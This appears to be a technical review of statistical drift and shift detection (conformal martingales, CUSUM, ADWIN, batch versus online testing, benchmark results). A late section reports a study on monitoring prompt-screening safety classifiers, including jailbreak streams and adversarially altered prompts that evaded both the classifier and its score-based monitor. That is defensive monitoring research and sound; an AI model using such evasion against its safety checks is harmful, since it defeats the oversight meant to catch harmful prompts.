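A bet on the average rank misses changes that make some images brighter and others darker. Kuang and Xia therefore offer a second bet, on ranks far from the middle, and a portfolio that splits the money equally between the two bets. In three simulations where the distribution changed symmetrically, the second bet and the portfolio detected nearly every change within 1,000 observations, while the first bet and the conditional method detected almost none.

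### What a small reference sample can't reveal

Even with a fixed reference sample, the predictive rank method suffers some contamination because its odds adapt to the new data. When images from a new scanner pile up in the top gap, the formula assigns that gap a higher probability. In Kuang and Xia's analysis, with n reference observations, the average signal at the tth new observation is (n + 1)/(n + t) times its initial strength. With 100 reference images, it falls to about half by the 100th new image and to a tenth by the 900th.

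Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. An endless stream of new X-rays reveals their distribution perfectly, but gives no further information about the old one. The new images may differ from the reference sample only because that sample was unusual, and watching for longer can't rule this out. Suppose brightness follows a bell curve and its mean moves by μ standard deviations. Kuang and Xia prove that any method with a 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm, whatever the distribution, has a power of at most

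Φ(√n × |μ| − 1.645)

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of a standard bell curve. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the ceiling is 72% with 20 reference images and 99.96% with 100. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove a related result for methods that compare each observation with all the earlier ones. If the change comes after a fixed number of observations, no method with such a limit on false alarms can be certain to detect every possible change, even with unlimited time.

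### Detecting late changes quickly

Lost capital still delays the original conditional method's alarms. Its gambler learns a bet from past p-values and pays tax on every bet, and the best values for several of its settings depend on how much time passes before the shift. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 reference values, the method's median delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation was 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 observations without a shift.

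Liu and colleagues treat each bet as an investment. The gambler can keep money in cash, put it in an asset that gains when p-values are high, or put it in one that gains when they are low. Before every observation, a new investor starts with a share of the initial capital that was held in cash until then. Later investors get smaller shares. Each investor spreads the money over all possible mixes of the three assets, so the mixes that do well come to hold most of the money. The user only has to choose α and δ.

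With this method, the median delay in simulations grew by only 2.2 to 3.8 observations each time the quiet period became e ≈ 2.7 times as long. For the shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 quiet observations, it detected 90% of shifts within 72 observations, compared with 245 for the original method. On ImageNet-C, a larger collection of artificially corrupted photographs, the median delays after 8,000 clean images, with 1,000 reference images, were 51 and 245.

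Bhattacharyya and Ramdas return to comparing each observation with all the earlier ones. They argue that CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can still be slow because the ratio Sₙ/Sᵢ is not always the capital of a fresh gambler. If a gambler spreads money over several bets, most of what remains after a long quiet period may be in the bets that lost least, and these may be useless for detecting the change that follows. They therefore start a new gambler, with the original mix of bets, before every observation. Giving successive gamblers shrinking stakes limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, while giving each gambler a stake of 1 guarantees an average run length.

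Their gamblers also learn what the change looks like. The software divides the p-values into short blocks and makes a histogram of each. In the next block, it rearranges the scale so that p-values in the ranges of the tallest bars become the highest, and the gamblers bet on high values. If a faulty scanner makes half the images too bright and half too dark, the p-values bunch near 0 and 1, and both groups end up at the top of the new scale. Under exchangeability, the rearranged p-values are still independent and uniform because the histogram uses only earlier p-values.

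For a change after T observations, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay is approximately

ln T / K

when T is large, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. With a guaranteed average run length of γ, ln γ replaces ln T. No method with the same guarantee can do better to a first approximation. If a bell curve moves by 1.2 standard deviations, K is 0.72, so after 10,000 quiet observations the formula gives about 13. A score that discards information about the change lowers K and lengthens the delay.

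Their comparisons with older methods are less informative about typical use. In one simulation, restarting detected the change about 350 times faster than a single gambler did, but that gambler's bet, f(p) = 0.15p^(−0.85), loses about 65% of the capital on each observation before the change. In another example, the delay of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts grows at least in proportion to √γ instead of ln γ. That example pairs a straight-line bet with a change that leaves the average p-value at 1/2, so the bet can't make money from the change.

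The table compares the three methods:

| | Conditional martingale with restarts | Predictive rank martingale | Restarted gamblers with learned bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares each observation with | A fixed reference sample | A fixed reference sample | All earlier observations |
| False-alarm guarantee | Probability at most α, unless the reference sample is unlucky | Probability at most α, averaged over reference samples | Probability at most α, or average run length at least γ |
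| Proven growth of the delay with the quiet period | Logarithmic | At most about the square root | Logarithmic |
| Main blind spot | Changes that move the average p-value by less than the tax | Changes that don't affect the chosen bets | Changes that come too early |

The delay results for the two fixed-reference methods also require a sufficiently large reference sample. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kuang and Xia compare their methods with the other paper's, only with the original conditional method and the standard one. Their results suggest using exact odds when reference images are scarce and restarts when the monitor will run for a long time.

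The restarts also take computing time. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's algorithm updates about t²/2 bets after the tth observation, or 50 million at the 10,000th patient. Liu and colleagues have a faster algorithm, but its total running time still grows slightly faster than the square of the number of observations.

### DDM, Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

Software for data streams often uses older and simpler detectors. The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004, tracks a classifier's error rate, so it needs the correct diagnosis for every patient. After i patients, the error rate e has a standard error of s = √(e(1 − e)/i). DDM stores the values of e and s from when their sum was lowest, as e_min and s_min. It gives a warning when the current e + s reaches e_min + 2s_min and an alarm when it reaches e_min + 3s_min.

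Suppose the error rate is 10% after 1,000 patients and e + s has never been lower, so the alarm level is 12.8%. If the classifier then starts misclassifying 30% of patients, the alarm comes after about 100 more patients. If the change came after 10,000 patients at the same 10% error rate, the alarm would take about 310 more, because DDM averages the new errors with all the old results.

The Page–Hinkley test can monitor any number x, such as an image's brightness or a 1 for each wrong diagnosis. It adds up how far each value exceeds the running average x̄, minus a tolerance a:

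m_t = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − a), summed over i = 1 to t

The monitor raises an alarm when m_t exceeds its lowest earlier value by a threshold λ. Subtracting the lowest value cancels the decline during the quiet period, as the top-ups do in CUSUM. With a = 0.05 and λ = 15, the jump in errors from 10% to 30% after 1,000 patients would again take roughly 100 patients to detect. This version detects only increases, but a mirrored version detects decreases.

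ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1. It checks many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

√( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) / 2 )

it drops the oldest data. With δ = 5%, 1,000 old values and 100 new ones, the averages must differ by 0.25. The jump from 10% to 30% would therefore take about 170 patients to detect. In practice, software often uses a less cautious approximation. Dropping old data keeps the window up to date, and the length of the window shows how long the average has been stable.

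| Detector | What it tracks | Needs labels? | What its guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | The overall error rate | Yes | No general guarantee |
| Page–Hinkley | Increases above the running average | Only to monitor errors | No guarantee without assumptions about the distribution |
| ADWIN | The average in a window of adjustable length | Only to monitor errors | The chance of a false alarm at each step, for independent values between 0 and 1 |

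Eliades and Papadopoulos (2024), in *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift*, write that, to their knowledge, only methods based on conformal martingales offer valid probabilistic guarantees. ADWIN is a partial exception, but its guarantee is of little use for long-term monitoring because it limits the probability of a false alarm only at each step. Even with δ = 0.1% per patient, the limits for a year of 5,200 patients add up to 5.2, and a total above 1 puts no useful limit on the probability of a false alarm during the year.

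Eliades and Papadopoulos also reduce the damage from false alarms. They train several classifiers on different amounts of data, combine their predictions by majority vote, and monitor each with its own martingale. When a martingale raises an alarm, they retrain only its classifier, while the others can continue to make predictions. If one martingale is slow to detect a real change, the classifiers already retrained can partly make up for the delay.

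## Is it better to test in batches or continuously?

On a fixed set of data, a batch test usually has more power than an online test, but its false alarm guarantee holds for only one use. An online test's guarantee holds however often the hospital checks the result.

### Repeating a batch test

Suppose the hospital compares each day's X-rays with a different part of its archive, at the 5% level. If nothing has changed and the daily tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

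1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

Rerunning the test on all the data collected so far also causes false alarms, though they build up more slowly because successive tests share most of their data. For a two-sided test of an average, the probability of a false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 32% after fifty. If the hospital never stops testing, it will eventually get a false alarm. *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2024) reports the same problem for a kernel test of whether data follow a specified distribution. The batch version beat the sequential one at every fixed sample size, but rerunning it after each observation raised its false alarm rate well above 5%.

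### Corrected levels and fixed schedules

The simplest fix is a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the daily significance level to 5%/30, or 0.17%. A one-sided test of an average that had 80% power to detect a given shift at the 5% level would then have 33% power, and restoring 80% would take 2.3 times as many images a day. But the test has a new chance to detect a lasting shift every day, so the hospital would notice it on about the third day on average.

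This correction covers only 30 days. To continue indefinitely, the hospital could test at a level of 0.05/(k(k + 1)) on day k, because these levels add up to 5% in total. By day 365 the level is 0.000037%, and a permutation test would need about 2.7 million shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

The hospital could instead test once, at the end of the month. This uses all the data at the full 5% level, but a scanner that breaks on the second day would go unnoticed for four weeks. Clinical trials often compromise by testing a few times on a planned schedule. Under a design that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, five equally spaced tests can each use a level of about 1.6%. A Bonferroni correction would give each test only 1%, because it doesn't account for the data that successive tests share.

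### What an online test pays

A test that lets you check the results at any time, such as the gambler's, is called anytime-valid. It can miss shifts that a batch test would detect, as an example in *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) shows. A value follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and its mean has moved from 0 to 0.3. After 100 observations, the ordinary batch test at the 5% level detects the shift 91% of the time. A gambler who knows the size of the shift in advance reaches a capital of 20 within those 100 observations 79% of the time, and one who has to learn the size along the way reaches it 47% of the time.

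But the batch test always takes 100 observations, while the gambler can stop early or continue past 100. Given unlimited time, a gambler who knows the size of the shift is certain to detect it, after about 70 observations on average. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) likewise found that a single batch test had more power at its planned sample size, but notes that a researcher gets that power only by choosing the sample size in advance.

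Part of the loss comes from the strict guarantee, which reserves some of the permitted false alarms for the distant future. The bet 1 − (p − 1/2) multiplies the capital by at most 1.5 per X-ray, so the capital can't reach 20 in the first seven X-rays, whatever they look like. A hospital that stops after seven therefore has no risk of a false alarm, although the guarantee allows 5%.

The fall from 79% to 47% has a different cause. The gambler must bet before seeing each result, and so uses the early observations mostly to learn what to bet on. A batch test, by contrast, can search the whole dataset for a pattern and then repeat the same search on every shuffle.

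An online test also can't use later observations to judge earlier ones. Suppose the scanner was faulty for the first 50 patients, then produced 1,000 normal images after being repaired. A conformal test ranks the 30th image only among the first 30 faulty images, so that image looks ordinary. Evidence of a shift can start to accumulate only at the 51st image, and it soon weakens as normal images join the comparison set (test-time contamination). A batch test can compare the 50 faulty images with the 1,000 normal ones.

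### Winning back some of the power

If the hospital knows when it will stop, it can lower the gambler's threshold. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the same gambler on simulated data in which nothing changes. For a conformal test, uniform random numbers can serve as the p-values. The hospital would simulate 999 such runs, record the highest capital in each, and use the 950th smallest as its threshold. If nothing has changed, the real run's highest capital is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. The threshold is valid only up to the chosen stopping date. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) also calculates lower thresholds for a conformal test, and finds that a test using them rejects more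 often than one with a threshold of 20.

Another way to save observations works without a stopping date. Capital above the threshold is wasted, because reaching the threshold is enough to sound the alarm. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, cap each payout at the amount needed to reach the threshold and use the money saved to raise the other payouts. With the bet 0.1p^(−0.9) and a capital of 1, a p-value below 0.28% would take the capital past the threshold of 20 at once. Such p-values are rare but account for 56% of the bet's expected payout, so capping them lets the other payouts rise by a factor of 2.2. For the milder bet 0.5p^(−0.5), the factor is only 1.013. In simulations with bell curves, the method needed 3.4% to 11.8% fewer observations when the gambler knew the alternative, and 6.3% to 13.9% fewer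 when the gambler had to learn it.

Koning and van Meer go further and turn a batch test into an online one that gives the same verdict at the end. At each step they calculate the probability that the batch test will reject, given the data so far and assuming that nothing has changed. In their example, if the first n of the 100 observations add up to S, this probability is

Φ((S − 16.45) / √(100 − n))

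Suppose a batch test uses 100 independent normal observations with variance 1 to check, at the 5% level, whether their mean has risen above 0. At any point before the batch is complete, we can calculate the probability that the test will reject, given the observations so far and assuming no shift. This probability starts at 5%. If the observations keep averaging 0.3, it rises to 42% after 50 observations and 95% after 80. Dividing it by 5% gives the capital of a gambler who starts with 1, bets at fair odds that the test will reject, and can never have more than 20.

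The probability usually reaches 100% only at the last observation, since the remaining data could still reverse the result. A hospital that raises an alarm at 90% has a false alarm rate of up to 5%/0.9, or 5.6%. It could also stop after 50 patients, use the 42% as the level for a new test on new patients, and keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. Anytime validity therefore does not reduce power at a date chosen in advance. The usual gambler has less power at 100 observations because the bets are chosen for fast growth over the long run. Koning and van Meer show that, for IID data, these bets correspond to a batch test planned for a huge sample at a tiny level.

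### The factor of N

A conformal test has a further handicap, because its gambler sees only p-values. Vovk bounds the resulting loss for sequences of N yes-or-no observations. He defines the upper conformal probability of an event E as the smallest starting capital with which some conformal gambler is sure to finish with at least 1 whenever E happens. He proves that

P_exch(E) ≤ P_conf(E) ≤ N × P_exch(E)

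where P_exch(E) is again the highest probability that any exchangeable distribution gives to E.

When betting on a single sequence, the gambler loses nothing by testing continuously instead of in a batch. Suppose the gambler bets everything on ten 0s followed by ten 1s. The first ten bets only return the stake, because a run of identical values gives no information about order. The 11th observation is the only 1 so far, and under exchangeability it was equally likely to be in any of the 11 positions, so a correct bet pays 11 times the stake. The next pays 12/2 times the stake, then 13/3, down to 20/10. Together, these bets multiply the capital by 184,756, the number of possible orders, which is the most that any valid test of exchangeability allows.

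The factor of N appears when E contains sequences with different numbers of 1s. An exchangeable distribution can put all its probability on sequences with the same number of 1s, so P_exch(E) depends only on the number of 1s that makes E most probable. The gambler doesn't know how many 1s there will be and so has to set aside money for each possible number.

Whether N is a large factor depends on how strong the evidence is. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to order 500 zeros and 500 ones, so the evidence against exchangeability in 1,000 observations can be that large. Dividing it by 1,000 leaves 10²⁹⁶, which is hardly different on a log scale. But if E has a probability of at most 0.01% under exchangeability, the bound guarantees only that some gambler multiplies the capital by 10. For an event at the 0.1% level, it guarantees no gain. The possible loss relative to tests of IID is a factor of 1.5N^1.5,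 or about 47,000 for N = 1,000.

The bound also applies to the best gambler for an event chosen in advance, but a standard strategy such as the Simple Jumper can do far worse.

### The USPS digits in both modes

Comparing the two modes on real data requires a common scale. To convert a p-value into an e-value, the hospital can treat it as a single round of betting, for example with

e = 1/(2√p)

The bet κp^(κ − 1) with κ = 1/2 converts a p-value of 5% to an e-value of 2.2 and a p-value of 1% to an e-value of 5. Reaching an e-value of 100 takes a p-value of 0.0025%. The guarantee requires choosing κ before seeing p. Choosing the best κ afterwards gives 1/(−e p ln p), where e ≈ 2.718. This formula gives 2.5 for a p-value of 5% and 8.0 for 1%. Some software reports the result as the Vovk–Sellke maximum p-ratio, but Vovk points out that it isn't a valid measure of evidence. Converting a p-value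 to an e-value and back loses a lot, since a p-value of 1% becomes an e-value of 5, whose reciprocal is a p-value of 20%.

Here are Vovk's results for the USPS digits on both scales:

| Test | Distance between digits | p-value | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartels's ratio test, batch | Euclidean | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.6 × 10⁴ |
| Bartels's ratio test, batch | Tangent | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Conformal test martingale, online | Euclidean | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10¹⁸ |

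The two tests use different statistics, so the online test's large apparent advantage may not come from testing online. Bartels's test compares each digit's score only with its neighbours' scores, while the gambler compares it with those of all the earlier digits. The results also depend heavily on details within each mode. Changing the distance reduced the batch p-value by a factor of 36,000, and a simpler gambler with the same scores finished with only about 2 × 10¹⁰. The conversion matters too, because averaging the bet over all values of κ would raise the first e-value in the table to 6.3 × 10⁷.

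A fairer comparison would use the same statistic in both modes. A batch test could compare the gambler's final capital with the final capital for every possible order of the digits. By Ville's inequality, the exact batch p-value would be no larger than the online one, but the hospital couldn't calculate the batch p-value until the last digit arrived.

### A batch test with e-values

Vovk (2023), in *Testing exchangeability in the batch mode with e-values and Markov alternatives*, combines the two approaches by betting once on a complete batch of 0s and 1s. The null hypothesis is exchangeability, which allows any distribution for the number of 1s. A valid e-value must therefore average at most 1 over all orderings of any batch.

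The alternative is a coin whose next toss depends on the previous one, with unknown switching probabilities. Vovk draws the probability of switching from 0 to 1, and that of switching from 1 to 0, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Averaging over all such coins gives a sequence z the probability

Q(z) = ½ × N₀₀! N₀₁! N₁₀! N₁₁! / ((N₀₀ + N₀₁ + 1)! (N₁₀ + N₁₁ + 1)!)

where N₀₁ is the number of times a 0 is followed by a 1, and so on. The e-value is Q(z) divided by the average of Q over all orders of z. Vovk proves that, if the alternative is true, no other valid e-value has a higher expected logarithm.

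Listing all the orders would be impractical, but he finds a formula for their total probability W. If the batch has equally many 0s and 1s, W is 1/(N₀ + 1), where N₀ is the number of 0s. Otherwise it is (N + 1)/(2M(M + 1)), where M is the larger of the two counts. The computing time therefore grows in proportion to N, and the program stores only a few counts.

For ten 0s followed by ten 1s, Q is 1/2,200 and W is 1/11. Dividing W by the 184,756 orders gives the average, and the e-value is 924. The gambler who guessed this exact sequence would have 184,756, but 924 is still strong evidence from a test that had to prepare for every possible pair of switching probabilities. (The pseudocode printed in the paper would return half this value, because it divides by 2W instead of W.)

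Vovk simulated 100,000 batches for each of two coins. The first is the sticky coin:

| Chance of repeating the last toss | Tosses | 5th percentile of e-value | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 0.95 | 18 | 923 |
| 60% | 400 | 1.0 | 159 | 360,000 |

The median e-values are useful evidence, but e-values vary widely between batches. With 20 tosses of the sticky coin, more than half of the batches give an e-value below 20. When Vovk instead drew new switching probabilities for each batch, the median e-value for 1,000 tosses was about 10¹⁶, but 5% of batches gave an e-value below 0.13. Some of the coins he drew produced almost exchangeable tosses, so there was little to detect.

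Unlike p-values, e-values from successive batches can be multiplied, and the product is again the capital of a gambler in a fair game. A hospital could therefore test every week's data this way without inflating its false alarm rate. For the sticky coin, three batches of 20 tosses would typically give a product of several thousand. But each e-value concerns only the order within its own batch, so the test would miss a new scanner installed between two batches.

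A fully online test can also do well against this kind of dependence if the gambler is designed for it. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, designed a conformal gambler for a coin with known switching probabilities. Its capital stayed close to the likelihood ratio between that coin and the best-fitting IID coin, while the Simple Jumper did poorly. A simplified version bets that the next p-value will fall on the same side of 1/2 as the last one. For the sticky coin, this multiplies the capital by 1.8 when the guess is right and by 0.2 when it is wrong. The simplification relies on about half of the tosses so far being heads. This is often not true of short sequences from the sticky coin, and the simplified gambler did noticeably worse on them.

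### Choosing a mode

A batch test is the better choice for a one-off audit of a finished dataset. The data won't change, so an early alarm has no benefit, and the auditor can judge each observation against all the others. The auditor must choose the test statistic before looking at the results, or correct for having tried several.

A daily job can use either batch or online testing. If a false alarm takes only ten minutes of a technician's time, the hospital can run a batch test every day at the 0.1% level and accept one false alarm per 1,000 days on average. If small changes matter, it is better to carry evidence over from one day to the next, as an online test does automatically, because evidence of a shift too weak to trigger any single day's test can accumulate over a month.

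When each wrong prediction on a live stream could harm a patient, waiting for a batch to fill is risky, and an online test can raise an alarm partway through the day. CUSUM or restarted betting tests suit a stream that may stay normal for years.

A batch test with a planned sample size is better when data are scarce. With 100 patients and no prospect of more, the drop from 91% to 47% in Koning and van Meer's example is a lot to give up for the freedom to stop early. If the hospital might have to stop early anyway, it can use their method to track the same batch test as the data arrive.

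When alarms are disruptive, for example because they take the pneumonia classifier out of service, the hospital can combine continuous and batch testing. It would run an online monitor with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the monitor raised an alarm, the hospital would run a batch test, also at the 5% level, on patients who arrive afterwards. The batch test should compare them with reference images that the monitor never used, since a false alarm may mean that its data were unusual. If nothing has changed, the chance that both tests raise an alarm is then at most 0.25%. Confirming a real change takes longer, however, because the hospital has to collect the second sample.

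## How well do detectors perform on real data?

Researchers usually test a detector by altering a dataset themselves and counting how often the detector raises an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on images, and many later studies build on it. The rankings of detectors differ from study to study, and only a few of the studies test changes that occurred naturally.

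### Detection rates on small images

Rabanser and colleagues started with MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They kept part of each collection unchanged as a reference sample and altered another part in one of ten ways. Some alterations added noise, or rotated, moved and enlarged the images. Others removed images of one class, or made tiny changes calculated to fool a classifier. They then ran each test at the 5% level on between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered part. These are the average detection rates over all the alterations:

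| What the test compares | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier's predicted probabilities (KS) | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The same classifier's final decisions (chi-squared) | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, one at a time (KS) | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| 32 numbers from an untrained autoencoder (KS) | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| The same 32 numbers together (MMD) | 43% | 61% | Not run |
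| A domain classifier's accuracy | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The predicted probabilities did best at all three sizes. Final decisions discard much of the information in those probabilities. For example, if blurred images lower the pneumonia classifier's probability from 95% to 70%, its decision doesn't change. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images, partly because it uses half of them for training. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction.

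An average over ten alterations depends on which ten the researchers chose, so it helps to separate them by strength. For the predicted probabilities, the rates were:

| Strength of the shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |

Twenty images are enough to detect a large shift about half the time, while a small one takes thousands. With 10,000 images, the test flagged the faintest noise (standard deviation 1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) in 10% of comparisons. There were 30 comparisons, covering two datasets, three fractions of altered images and five random splits. The test therefore raised 3 alarms, which is hard to distinguish from the 5% rate expected by chance.

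Missing classes were also hard to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues removed some or all images of one class, the test detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000. In the mildest version, they removed a tenth of the class, so a sample of 100 would contain about nine images of that class instead of ten.

Detectors also miss more shifts when a smaller fraction of the images is altered. With 100 images, the average detection rate was 64% when the alteration affected every image and 25% when it affected one in ten.

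### Tabular data change the ranking

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt point out that most deployed models work with tables, not images. They tested detectors on 21 tabular datasets, including credit-card transactions and insurance quotes, with ten types of simulated shift and samples of 10 to 2,000 rows. The classifier whose outputs they monitored was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. With 1,000 rows, the detection rates for five of the shifts were:

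| Simulated shift | Predicted probabilities | Features, one at a time | Domain classifier | Probabilities and features combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Only rows resembling the smallest class kept | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subtle changes calculated to fool the classifier | 21% | 43% | 42% | 45% |
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
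| Unusual rows thinned out | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |

Tests on predicted probabilities, which worked best for images, did worse here than simple tests on the features, except when the class proportions changed. This is probably because a table has far fewer columns than an image has pixels, and each column usually means something by itself. The random forest was also trained on only 1,000 rows, and shift is harder to detect from the predictions of a weak classifier.

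Some of the missed shifts were nearly impossible to detect. In the credit-card data, only 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent. Removing a quarter of the legitimate ones raises the expected number of frauds in 1,000 rows from 1.7 to 2.3, a change too small for any test to detect reliably.

Combining the two approaches gave the best overall accuracy, 54% with 100 rows and 83% with 2,000. These figures include one comparison with no shift for every ten with a shift, so a detector that never reported a shift would score about 9%. With ten rows, the single detectors scored between 10% and 13%, so they detected almost no shifts.

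Part of the combination's advantage comes from its alarm level. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt calibrated that level on undisturbed data, but the single detectors in the table used the standard Bonferroni-corrected level. For predicted probabilities in two-class problems, the calibrated level averaged 8.9%, compared with 2.5% for the corrected level. Calibration also made the single detectors more sensitive.

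Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt probably understate how often a single run would raise an alarm, because they averaged the p-values from five runs and counted a detection only if the average was below the significance level. Four p-values of 0.001 and one of 0.3 average 0.061, which counts as a miss at the 5% level even though four of the five runs would have raised an alarm.

### How soon a monitor reacts

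The natural measure of a detector's performance on a data stream is its delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured this delay for four classifiers that screen prompts sent to language models. Each stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from a different source, most of them harmful. One source consisted of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The monitor used a KS test to compare the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with the same number from the start of the stream.

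The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams. But in 68 of them the alarm came before the change, and for 45 the monitor also raised an alarm on a matching stream with no change. Seven streams had both problems. Leong counts only the remaining 694 (86.8%) as detections.

The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200, but it depended heavily on the combination of classifier and shift. DeBERTa, a small text classifier, raised an alarm after an average of 24 jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a much larger model, took 94 prompts when the new prompts were in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore. When the new prompts were harmful requests paraphrased by another model, DeBERTa took 28 prompts and Llama Guard took 70.

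The shortest detection delays are largely due to the window size. If every new prompt scores outside the normal range, 29% of a 100-prompt window has changed after 29 new prompts, and the KS statistic is about 0.29. That is close to the alarm threshold of 0.292 in one of Leong's experiments with DeBERTa.

This also explains why the monitor misses a small but persistent change. If only 10% of prompts come from the new source, the gap stays near 0.10 no matter how long the stream runs, and only random variation can push it over the threshold. In a simulation of such mixtures, the KS monitor needed at least 20% new prompts to detect 80% of changes. CUSUM, which accumulates evidence, did so with 4%, but took about 930 prompts. Leong drew the new scores from an artificial distribution and started every detector exactly when the change began, so these figures are less realistic than the delays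 above.

A monitor that uses only a classifier's scores can also miss an attack that succeeds against that classifier. Leong tested 22 prompts that an automated attack had altered until DeBERTa rated them as safe. Their scores looked like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor that used DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs.

Leong's comparison of KS with a betting test shows that an experiment's design can determine which detector performs better. An earlier version of the paper reported that the betting test was better at detecting weak shifts, but that test used the average of 500 reference scores, while KS used only the first 100 scores of the stream. When Leong gave KS the same 500 scores, its average delay on abrupt shifts was 27.5 prompts, compared with 35.7 for the betting test. KS was also faster in the weak-shift experiment, and Leong withdrew the claim. The two tests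 are still designed to give different guarantees, because a calibrated KS threshold covers only streams of the length used to calibrate it.

### Software toolkits

Anyone who wants to use these methods can find free implementations. They differ in what they examine:

| Toolkit | What it examines | Some of its methods |
|---|---|---|
| Alibi-Detect | A window of new data against a reference sample | KS, Cramér–von Mises, MMD, least-squares density difference |
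| NannyML | A window of new data against a reference sample | KS, Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances |
| PyTorch-OOD | One observation at a time | Scores based on a network's outputs or internal features |
| Cleanlab | The order of a single dataset | The nearest-neighbour test described earlier |

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* tests the first three toolkits on aerial photographs. The researchers trained networks to recognise types of land in one collection, then applied them to two others from different places and sources. The accuracy of ResNet-18, the smallest network, fell from 98% to 84% on one of these. The toolkits compared the networks' internal features in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images.

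Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative curves instead of using only the largest gap, had a high detection rate even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance had a low detection rate with small windows, but the rate rose as the windows grew. No general ranking emerged, because the same detector could behave differently with a different network or dataset.

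The study also measured computing time, which matters on a drone. Alibi-Detect's KS test ran faster than NannyML's. Alibi-Detect's MMD and density-difference methods used a graphics processor, so they took less time than the methods that ran on an ordinary processor. These timings exclude the time needed to collect a window of pictures. A drone that takes a picture every two seconds needs more than two minutes to fill a window of 64.

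PyTorch-OOD avoids that wait by scoring each image separately, which takes 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds. But a single image contains much less evidence. For ResNet-18, a random shifted image scored as more unusual than a random normal one only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the method. A threshold that caught 95% of the shifted images would also flag 83% to 88% of the normal ones. The hospital could use these scores to find unusual X-rays, but it would need to combine scores from many X-rays to decide whether its patients had changed.

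### Alarms on undisturbed data

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate. The aerial study's detection rate is the share of shifted windows that a detector flags, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The studies also differ in how much attention they give to undisturbed data:

| Data | Amount of new data | Shifts detected | Alarms on undisturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|
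| Small images (Rabanser and colleagues) | 100 to 10,000 images | 47% to 79% with the best method | Checked, but not included in the tables of rates |
| Tables (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt) | 100 to 2,000 rows | 54% to 83% accuracy with the best combination | Alarm level calibrated to give 5% |
| Aerial photographs | 16 to 64 images | More with larger windows | Not part of the detection rate |
| Prompts (Leong) | Average delay of 24 to 94 prompts | 86.8% | 2.0% to 9.5% |

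The numbers of observations in this table depend mostly on the size of the shifts. Leong's streams switch abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and the aerial collections come from different sources. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues included noise too faint to see.

Leong set each KS threshold so that about 3% of undisturbed streams should raise an alarm. The measured rates were 2.0% for the classifier Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. Each threshold came from only 50 streams, so it was imprecise.

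These rates also cover very short periods. The monitor can't raise an alarm during the first 200 or 400 prompts, depending on its window, so in a 500-prompt stream it could raise a false alarm only during the last 300 or 100. Over months of use, the risk of a false alarm would be much higher. Leong also cautions that the rates aren't an independent estimate, because all the undisturbed streams used the same 500 prompts, as did one of the streams used to set the threshold.

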